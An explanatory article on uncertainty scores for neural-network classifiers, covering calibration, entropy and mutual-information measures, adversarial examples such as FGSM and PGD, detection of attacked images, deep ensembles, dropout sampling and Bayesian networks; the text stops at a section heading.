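# Using prediction uncertainty to decide when to trust a model and to defend against adversarial examples

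## What an uncertainty score is and the two uses made of it

Uncertainty estimation gives each prediction of a trained model a number, called an uncertainty score, that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are neural networks that sort an input such as a photograph into one of a fixed list of classes. The score has two uses. The first is abstention, where the model gives no answer when the score is high, and a person or a backup system takes the case. The second is defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause a mistake. A high score might reveal the alteration.

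### From an input to class probabilities

A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Nearly all the work on this subject uses two collections of such examples, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. (CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes.) MNIST and CIFAR-10 are appealing partly because they are tiny by current standards, so new methods can be tried on them quickly.

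Given an image x, the network computes one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and truck, and the logits are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The prediction is "cat", with a confidence of 0.84. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label.

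The easiest uncertainty score to compute is one minus the top probability, here 0.16. For many networks, that doesn't mean a 16% chance of error. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure how far real networks fell short, they sorted test predictions into 15 bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A 110-layer ResNet had an average gap of 4.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 16.53 on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had a gap of only 4.85 on CIFAR-100. The ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

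Their explanation is that once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, the loss can still fall if the probabilities move closer to 1, so training keeps inflating them. In one run on CIFAR-100, the error on test images dropped from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which the loss on those images got worse. The network chose the right class more often, but its probabilities became less accurate.

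Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence by dividing every logit by a single number T, which the developer tunes on held-out data. With T = 2, the cat's 0.84 becomes 0.63 and the prediction stays "cat". On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ResNet's gap from 16.53 points to 1.26. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) still describes deep classifiers as frequently overconfident before any such correction. Temperature scaling works best on data that resemble the held-out set. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that, even after temperature scaling, every model examined had higher calibration error when the test images came from a different distribution.

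Softmax probabilities have two further limits that are unrelated to tuning. First, they must add up to one, and a digit classifier has no "none of these" option, so when it receives a photograph of a shoe it still spreads its full probability over the ten digits. Second, they come from one setting of the weights, while many other settings would fit the training data about as well and might disagree about a new image. Ensembles and dropout sampling try to include that disagreement in the score by using predictions from several networks.

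### Grading a score

Both uses require choosing a threshold and flagging every input that scores above it. For example, a model might make seven predictions, three wrong with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four right with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three wrong predictions, a true-positive rate of 67%, and one of the four right ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 flags all three wrong predictions but also half of the right ones.

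The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it, ROC-AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. The example has twelve such pairs, and the wrong prediction has the higher score in nine of them, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate wrong predictions from right ones perfectly. The same measure can evaluate an attack detector, with attacked inputs in place of wrong predictions and clean inputs in place of right ones.

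AUC does not depend on how rare the bad inputs are, which matters a good deal for detectors. Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and 100 of its 10,000 inputs are attacks. It flags 90 attacks and 990 harmless inputs, so 11 of every 12 alarms are false.

### Adversarial examples

These attacks go back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would make the network assign it a wrong class they had chosen. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see.

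Later work mostly sets a limit on the size of the change instead, then searches within that limit for the change that most harms the model's predictions. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Most commonly, no pixel may change by more than ε. For MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a usual budget is 0.3, which allows visible changes but leaves the digit readable. For CIFAR-10, it is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

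Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe called the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss and y is the correct label. While training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, FGSM uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, which indicates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each pixel changes by the full ε.

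Goodfellow and colleagues argue that so slight a change matters because its effects add up across pixels. In a weighted sum over n pixels with an average absolute weight of m, changing each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε·m·n. With MNIST's 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 9.8, easily enough to outweigh a logit. Neural networks are not linear, but on this account they are close enough to linear for the same kind of perturbation to work.

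They reported that on MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM made a network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a similar network misclassified 87.15% and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the incorrect labels. An abstention rule based on the top probability would have let most of these errors through. Training on attacked images reduced the MNIST error under attack to 17.9%, but the remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%.

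FGSM takes one large step and trusts that the gradient at the start holds good all the way. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to within ε of its original value. The search usually begins at a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss might exist. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, according to *Adversarial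 Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

Their CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of attack matters. The results all come from one network, which they had hardened by training it on PGD-attacked images (adversarial training).

| Attack, with ε = 8 | Network whose gradients the attacker used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% |
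| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on ordinary images only | 86.0% |

Testing this network with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by ten percentage points. An ordinary network loses much more accuracy under attack. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, FGSM alone reduced one's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

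The middle column of the table shows what the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the architecture and the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Such an attacker can estimate gradients from queries, often fewer than a thousand, or build a substitute network and attack it in the hope that the same attack works on the original. The last two rows of the table are attacks of this kind, and the final one achieved almost nothing. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical, but white-box attacks are worth studying because they show the worst case. A defence tested only with attacks made on a substitute network may therefore look much stronger than it is.

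### Who asked for each use

The case for abstention came from people thinking about deployment. In Guo and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake if its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnosis network with low confidence should pass the patient to a doctor. A policy brief by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also calls for systems that "know what they don't know", such as a chatbot that displays a confidence score beside its answers.

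Researchers worried about more capable AI have also wanted models to signal when they are unsure. In the 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor described a cat detector trained only on images of house cats and dogs. Those images don't settle whether a lion counts as a cat, so the classifier should flag a picture of a lion as ambiguous and check with a human overseer. Taylor outlined a method that keeps several models that fit the past data and asks for a label whenever they disagree by more than a set amount. The known guarantees for this method assume that the true model is among the candidates, which Taylor conceded is unrealistic. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues argued in the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that human monitors who cannot tell when to override a model may defer to it too much.

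Detection has a separate history, which *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) traces to 2017, when Feinman and colleagues proposed catching adversarial examples with the uncertainty of dropout networks and Rawat and colleagues tried four Bayesian methods against FGSM on MNIST. In 2018, Smith and Gal used stronger attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. The shared intuition was that an altered image lies away from the natural images the models learned from, where training has not made the models agree. Hendrycks and colleagues' agenda also suggests trying to give attacked inputs low confidence, and lists intruder and malware detectors among the systems that need protecting.

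The intuition was reasonable. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, images built to fool one small MNIST network fooled a slightly larger one only 6.6% of the time, and images built to fool the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. The two networks would therefore have disagreed about most of these images. But each image was built to fool a single network, and nobody had yet tried to fool both at once.

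### Accident and opponent

Abstention and detection differ in how the errors arise. In abstention, nobody intends them; they come from inputs such as a blurred scan or an odd camera angle. A developer can therefore measure how often the score misses an error on a held-out sample and expect about the same rate in use, provided the inputs keep coming from the same source. In detection, an attacker picks inputs after the score is in place, and picks them because the score fails on them. A good average over past inputs is then weak evidence that the score will catch an attack.

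Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, enough to make them hardly readable, and 51% were still classified correctly. When they instead searched for perturbations that would cause errors, a standard deviation of about 0.06 was enough to reduce accuracy to 0%. The effects of random changes to individual pixels cancel on average, whereas a search finds changes whose effects add up.

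A white-box attacker can use the same search to find an image that is misclassified and also has a low uncertainty score, because the score is a function of the same pixels and usually has a usable gradient. An attack designed around a specific defence in this way is called an adaptive attack.

Not every real attacker goes to such trouble. NIST describes a case, reported by Apruzzese and colleagues, in which a commercial detector of phishing web pages sends the inputs it marks as uncertain to security analysts. The researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 of these, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing gradients. The same queue caught both ordinary inputs the detector was uncertain about and crude attempts to evade it. The count covers only pages in the queue, so it doesn't show how many altered pages the detector passed with confidence.

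## Choosing what to measure

Suppose a developer has T models for the same task, each with different weights. They could be the members of an ensemble or T runs of dropout sampling, both explained in the next section. For a given input, model i gives class k the probability pᵢₖ, and p̄ₖ is the average of pᵢₖ over the T models. Researchers mostly choose among five scores. In their formulas, C is the number of classes and H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ is the entropy of a set of probabilities.

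- One minus the top probability: 1 − maxₖ p̄ₖ
- Predictive entropy: H(p̄)
- Expected entropy: (1/T) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)
- Mutual information: H(p̄) − (1/T) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)
- Variance: (1/C) Σₖ (1/T) Σᵢ (pᵢₖ − p̄ₖ)²

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C for C classes, when every class has the same probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so the maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes and 2.303 for ten. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the models' average prediction, and expected entropy is the average of the entropies of their individual predictions. The gap between the two is the mutual information, which is above zero only when the models' predictions differ. A single network makes only one prediction per input, so its mutual information and variance are always zero.

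### Noise and ignorance

Researchers usually compute more than one uncertainty score because a model can be unsure for different reasons. Smith and Gal (2018) give the standard account in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. For example, a model that predicts fair coin flips should answer 50/50 no matter how many flips it has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The training data leave the weights poorly determined, so models that fit those data equally well give different answers on a new input.

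Mutual information is supposed to isolate the epistemic part. It measures how much we would learn about the weights, on average, from seeing an input's true label. If every sampled model gives 50/50, we learn nothing, because the label is equally likely under all of them. If half the models predict "cat" and half predict "dog", all with certainty, the label rules out half of them. In this split, expected entropy is the aleatoric part and predictive entropy is the total. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes the split as standard for abstention, detecting unfamiliar inputs and active learning (choosing which inputs to label next).

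Two models and two classes are enough to show the difference:

| Predictions of the two models | One minus top | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

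Predictive entropy is the same in the top two rows, although the models agree in the first and contradict each other in the second. Mutual information and variance distinguish the two rows, but both are zero in the first, even though the prediction there is split 50/50.

Variance began as an ad hoc substitute for mutual information. Smith and Gal showed that expanding the logarithms in mutual information as a series gives variance as the leading term, up to a constant factor, which may be why variance had worked fairly well. The two scores can still rank inputs differently. If two models put the probability of a class at 0.45 and 0.55, the variance is 0.0025 and the mutual information is 0.005. If they put it at 0.001 and 0.101, the variance is the same but the mutual information is 0.034, because the logarithm gives more weight to differences between very small probabilities.

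### Three awkward images

If a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7, good models will agree that it is ambiguous, so predictive entropy is high and mutual information is low. Predictive entropy is the better score here for deciding when to abstain. The model has about an even chance of being wrong, and a person should look at the digit whether the uncertainty comes from the handwriting or the training set. For attack detection, mutual information is better, because nobody has tampered with the image and a high score would be a false alarm.

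Smith and Gal tested this with images halfway between two MNIST digits, made in two ways. One was to average the pixels, which gives something like a double exposure that no one would write. The other used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Averaging two digits' numbers before reconstructing gives an image that still looks like handwriting, but of an ambiguous digit. Predictive entropy rose for both kinds of image. Mutual information had a clear peak along the path of pixel blends but stayed roughly constant along the path through the autoencoder's compressed space. A comparison over 3,000 such midpoints showed the same contrast. Mutual information therefore behaves as a detector requires, if attacked images do lie away from natural ones.

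Every score failed on the third image, a meaningless shape that Smith and Gal found by searching the autoencoder's compressed space. Their dropout network classified it as a 2 with high confidence. They also found large regions, far from any training data, where predictive entropy was high but mutual information was low. The sampled models gave similar, uncertain predictions there, so a developer who relied on mutual information alone would have missed inputs that predictive entropy, the cruder score, caught. Smith and Gal blamed the dropout approximation, which explores only a small part of the weight settings that fit the data.

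The sensible starting point for abstention is therefore a score that counts both kinds of doubt, which is why Feng and colleagues use predictive entropy in their abstention rule. One minus the top probability also counts both, but the two scores can disagree when there are more than two classes. If the probabilities are accurate, the prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a 50% chance of error and an entropy of 0.693, while (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a lower chance of error, 40%, but a higher entropy, 0.950. If all mistakes are equally bad, one minus the top probability ranks these predictions correctly and entropy doesn't.

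### Why a confident mistake shows little disagreement

Entropy is never negative. Mutual information equals predictive entropy minus expected entropy, so it can never exceed predictive entropy:

0 ≤ mutual information ≤ H(p̄)

An averaged prediction of (0.99, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.056 nats, and its mutual information can't be higher than that, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The mutual information reaches this limit only if every model is completely certain, with 99 out of 100 choosing one class and one choosing the other.

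The limit on mutual information is tighter with fewer models. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, worked out which combinations of expected entropy and mutual information a finite set of models can produce. If one of five models were certain of the other class, the average could be at most 0.8. An average of 0.99 therefore requires at least one model to be less than certain, and that uncertainty counts as expected entropy. They proved a result for two classes that limits the mutual information of five models averaging (0.99, 0.01) to about 0.016 nats. Their extension to more classes is a conjecture supported by simulations.

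Smith and Gal point out that an attack that makes a wrong prediction confident also lowers its entropy, which forces mutual information down even if the attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. If an attack brought the averaged prediction of several ten-class models to 97.6% confidence, the level in Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM experiment on MNIST, the models' mutual information could be at most 0.17 nats, compared with a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes.

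Detection is still possible under this bound. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips leaves the averaged prediction near 50/50, where the bound allows a lot of disagreement. Clean images may also have even lower scores than attacked ones, and a detector only needs the two groups to differ. Smith and Gal reported that mutual information separated them, a result that Feng and colleagues later attributed to implementation errors. But the bound means that an attack strong enough to make the averaged prediction confidently wrong also suppresses the disagreement a detector would use.

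### Are there really two kinds?

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty became popular in machine learning in the late 2010s. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a widely cited survey of it. Since 2024, critics have repeatedly questioned both the concepts and whether the formulas measure them.

The usual definition calls epistemic uncertainty the part that more data can remove, but what counts as removable depends on how one sets up the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, the textbook case of pure chance, which becomes partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's physical state. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the distinction but notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example,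 a sharper scan might settle whether a digit is a 1 or a 7. Its definitions hold the available features fixed, so that epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the true class probabilities given those features, and aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain if we knew them. This seems a reasonable fix and has few drawbacks as long as people specify which features they mean.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which mutual information, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, conflicts with the standard definition, uncertainty that "goes away with more training data". Inputs are of two types, A and B, and a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Labels for type A are coin flips independent of the bit, and labels for type B are equal to it. All the training data are of type A. The mutual information between the hidden bit and the label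 of a type-B input is then log 2, the maximum, and it stays there however much type-A data one collects. A single type-B label would reduce it to zero. All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the standard measure, but none of it is by the definition.

Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data or other, but notes that reducibility then depends on which data one can get. Young also notes that active-learning systems that respond to a high score by collecting more of the same data rely on the stricter meaning, that more of the same data would reduce the uncertainty. Young proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that needs data from elsewhere. The example is extreme because it has no type-B data at all, but a small amount barely helps. If one training input in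 10,000 is of type B, a developer needs on the order of 10,000 inputs before the uncertainty falls much. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, also want a third category, for uncertainty about the domain.

People who accept the concept of epistemic uncertainty still disagree about how to measure it. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, describe a learner that has narrowed a two-class problem down to two candidate models. One gives the first class a probability of 1, and the other gives it a probability of 0. Measured by mutual information, the learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum, 0.693. But the learner has ruled out every other model, so its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero under a definition that counts the remaining models. A learner that treats every probability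 from 0 to 1 as equally plausible seems more uncertain, yet its mutual information is only 0.193.

In 2023, Wimmer and colleagues made failures of this sort the basis of a formal case against mutual information. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites that case as a reason to use variance for each class separately, which splits as

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/T) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1/T) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

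with the aleatoric part first on the right and the epistemic part second. I doubt

 that this escapes the problem, because the epistemic part is 0.25 for the learner with two candidates and only 0.083 for the one that has ruled nothing out.

There is also evidence that the two estimates hardly differ in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Mucsányi and colleagues' comparison of twelve methods, in which the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones. If two scores put inputs in nearly the same order, choosing between them changes few decisions. Poor approximations may partly explain the similarity, but some overlap is to be expected anyway, because a model that has high epistemic uncertainty about an input can't reliably estimate how noisy its label is.

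Christensen and colleagues add that the epistemic estimate shrinks when models are confident. They trained image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million weights, and as the networks grew, the share of predictive entropy that came from disagreement fell to about 20%. Larger ensembles raised the share. Young shows that disagreement can almost vanish while the true uncertainty stays the same. In a noisy version of the hidden-bit problem, the correct mutual information was 0.368 nats throughout, but the estimate from eight small networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all eight had learned the same answer with the right amount of uncertainty. That result applies when training leads every network to one best prediction, which is unusual for an ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset.

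*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) proposes dropping both labels because researchers have attached too many different quantities to them. Instead, it starts with a loss for each possible mistake and defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, calculated from the model's own probabilities. This definition gives variance for squared error and entropy for log loss. If every error has the same loss, it gives one minus the top probability, which supports using that score to decide when the model should abstain.

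Others think researchers can keep the distinction. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the words but have authors define them each time. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) cites a 2026 defence by Sale and colleagues, who blame the current mathematics rather than the distinction itself. Alamri and colleagues argue that the rival measures don't contradict each other, since each follows from a different choice of loss. They also argue that whether disagreement between models is epistemic depends on how the models will be used. It is uncertainty about which model to pick if a developer will deploy only one, but part of the average's entropy if the developer will deploy the average.

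Their derivation also has a term that none of the five scores includes, the distance between the averaged prediction and the true class probabilities. When all the models are confidently wrong in the same way, entropy and disagreement are both small, but this distance is large. A developer can't compute it from the models' outputs alone and has to check predictions against labelled data.

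## Computing the score with an ensemble or with dropout

The models that these scores compare commonly come from an ensemble or from dropout sampling. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Dropout sampling needs only one network, trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to help stop the network from fitting its training data too closely. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on, each run uses a different subset of the units and gives a slightly different prediction.

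### The deep-ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard recipe:

1. Choose the number of networks. Five is the default.
2. Start each network from its own random weights.
3. Train each one on the full training set, in its own random order, using a proper scoring rule as the loss.
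4. Optionally, also train on FGSM-attacked copies of the inputs, with a perturbation budget of 1% of the input range.
5. For a new input, average the class probabilities from all the networks.

A proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy, is a loss that is lowest, on average, when the model reports the true probabilities. If 70% of a certain kind of image are cats, a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 has an average cross-entropy of 0.61, and one that gives it 0.9 has an average of 0.76. A loss equal to the probability assigned to the wrong class would instead be lowest, on average, when the model gives "cat" a probability of 1, so it would reward overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found that networks trained with cross-entropy can still be overconfident.

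Many older ensemble methods trained each model on its own random resample of the training data. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse. Random starting weights and shuffling the data produced enough variety among the models.

When the target is a number, such as a house price, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², which estimates the noise in the data. The ensemble's variance is the average of the σ² values (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of the μ values (the epistemic part). If two networks predict 10 and 12, each with a noise variance of 4, the ensemble's variance is 4 + 1 = 5.

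### Results against dropout

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks on ten regression datasets that Gal and Ghahramani (2015) had used to test dropout in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. The table shows the negative log-likelihood on six of these datasets. This is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the true value, so lower is better.

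| Dataset | Dropout | One network with learned noise | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete strength | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | −0.95 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Protein structure | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

The ensemble was clearly better than dropout on the energy, robot-arm and naval data and close to it on the rest. But a single network that learned the noise also beat dropout on those three datasets, and adding the other four networks did not improve the naval result. Gal and Ghahramani's dropout networks assumed one noise level for a whole dataset, so much of the ensemble's advantage probably comes from learning the noise. The dropout figures also came from fairly short training runs, and Gal and Ghahramani reported in October 2016 that training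 ten times longer improved them considerably.

Disagreement between networks was a poor substitute for training each network to predict the noise in the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks to predict only the mean on a dataset of song release years, and used the spread of the networks' predictions as the uncertainty. The resulting 80% prediction intervals contained only 20% of the true values.

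For classification, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles with an equal number of dropout runs on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The ensembles had better accuracy and probabilities on both. Adversarial training, step 4 of the recipe, helped on MNIST, but on SVHN its small benefit faded as the ensemble grew, and the researchers say it isn't always necessary.

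The experiment on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, tested ensembles alone. The error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so five networks gave almost 90% of the improvement that ten did.

### Why networks trained on the same data disagree

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss. The loss of a large network has many separate low regions, often called modes or basins, and different starting weights lead to different ones. The resulting networks fit the training data about equally well but classify some new images differently.

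*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 by the angle between their weight vectors and by the share of images they labelled differently. Copies saved at different points of one training run were similar on both measures. Networks trained from different random starts had weight vectors at nearly right angles, and their labels differed much more. The labels are better evidence than the angles, because renumbering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector without changing any prediction.

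Their formula for networks with unrelated mistakes gives a disagreement rate of 18.9% for two ten-class networks that are each 90% accurate. Exactly one network would be right on 18% of images, and the two would give different wrong answers on 0.9%. Real ensembles disagree less than this, so their members share some mistakes.

Random starts contributed more variety than random data order. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes an earlier finding that may explain why. Runs that share their early training and then see the data in different orders end at weights connected by a straight line of low loss, so the early steps largely determine which basin the network reaches.

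Fort and colleagues also generated extra networks from a single trained one, by using dropout and by randomly changing its weights in several ways. These networks made predictions close to the original's. Five networks trained independently on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers from SVHN had a disagreement of 0.384, on a measure that equals mutual information up to a constant factor. Samples from one training run scored 0.153, and random changes to the weights gave between 0.034 and 0.155, depending on the method. Fort and colleagues gave no dropout figure for this test, but in their other comparisons dropout also produced less variety than independent training at a given accuracy.

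### Bayesian neural networks

An ensemble tries a handful of weight settings that fit the data. Bayesian statistics specifies which settings should count and by how much. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w before training, often a bell curve around zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the training data D:

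p(w | D) ∝ p(w) · Πₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

A setting has a high posterior probability if it was plausible at the start and gives the training labels high probabilities. The prediction for a new input x averages over every setting:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose there were only two possible settings, with posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and they gave "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The predicted probability of "cat" would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. More data would concentrate the posterior further, so the disagreement between the settings would affect the prediction less and less.

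A real network has thousands or millions of weights, so nobody can compute the integral over them exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the exact answer. It treats minus the logarithm of the posterior as the height of a landscape, so that settings of the weights with high posterior probability lie in valleys. The algorithm places an imaginary ball at the current setting, gives it a random push and uses the gradient to simulate its path in many small steps. The ball's final position usually becomes the next sample. If numerical errors have changed the ball's total energy too much, the algorithm may reject the move and keep the current setting as the next sample. Over a long enough run, the share of samples in each region approaches that region's posterior probability.

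Each small step of HMC needs the gradient over the whole training set, which takes far too much compute for everyday use. Researchers use HMC mainly as a reference for judging methods that need less compute. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Izmailov and colleagues confirmed with HMC runs in 2021 that these less demanding approximations often differ substantially from the true posterior.

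Variational inference is one of the cheaper methods. It picks a simple family of distributions q(w) and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Substituting Bayes' rule into it gives

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = log p(D) − E_q[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w))

where E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. The term log p(D) is the hard one to compute, but it doesn't depend on q, so the search can ignore it and minimize the other two. The second term rewards weights that fit the data, and the third keeps q close to the prior.

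The best-known version, Bayes by Backprop, gives every weight its own bell curve with a mean and a width, which doubles the number of values to learn. A simple q also tends to settle in one valley, because this divergence heavily penalizes putting probability where the posterior has almost none, such as on the ridges between valleys. Fort and colleagues suggest this is one reason ensembles, which reach several valleys, do better in practice than Bayesian networks.

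Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe their ensembles as non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and gradually singles it out. An ensemble keeps combining its members, which they argue can work better when none of the candidates is true.

### Dropout as variational inference

Gal and Ghahramani showed that a developer who trains with dropout has, in effect, already done variational inference. Let M be the trained weight matrix of a layer. With dropout on, the layer uses

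W = M · diag(z)

where each entry of z is 1 with probability p, the keep-probability, and 0 otherwise. Each column of W is therefore either the trained column or all zeros. Now take the distribution of these random matrices as q. Drawing weights from q is then the same operation as running the layer with dropout, as *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) points out.

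The training objectives also match. The variational objective includes the average fit to the data under q, and one random draw per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it. Dropout training makes such a draw each time it computes the loss with some units off. The divergence from the prior becomes, approximately, a penalty on squared weights, which developers often add anyway as weight decay. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the posterior belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions.

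The procedure is short:

1. Train a network with dropout and weight decay in the usual way.
2. For a new input, leave dropout on and run the network T times, with a new random choice of units each time.
3. Use the average of the T outputs as the prediction and compute the uncertainty score from their spread. In regression, add the noise variance.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs to draw their graphs but found that ten gave reasonable estimates. In one demonstration, they rotated a handwritten 1 in twelve steps. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. On the images labelled 5, the probabilities varied widely between runs, so one run could give a label a high probability and the next could give it a low one.

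Dropout also had a better log-likelihood than an older variational method on all ten regression datasets. On the Boston housing data, the negative log-likelihood was 2.90 for the older method and 2.46 for dropout. But it was 2.59 with the dropout rate set to zero, so dropout itself accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

### Does the spread shrink as data grow?

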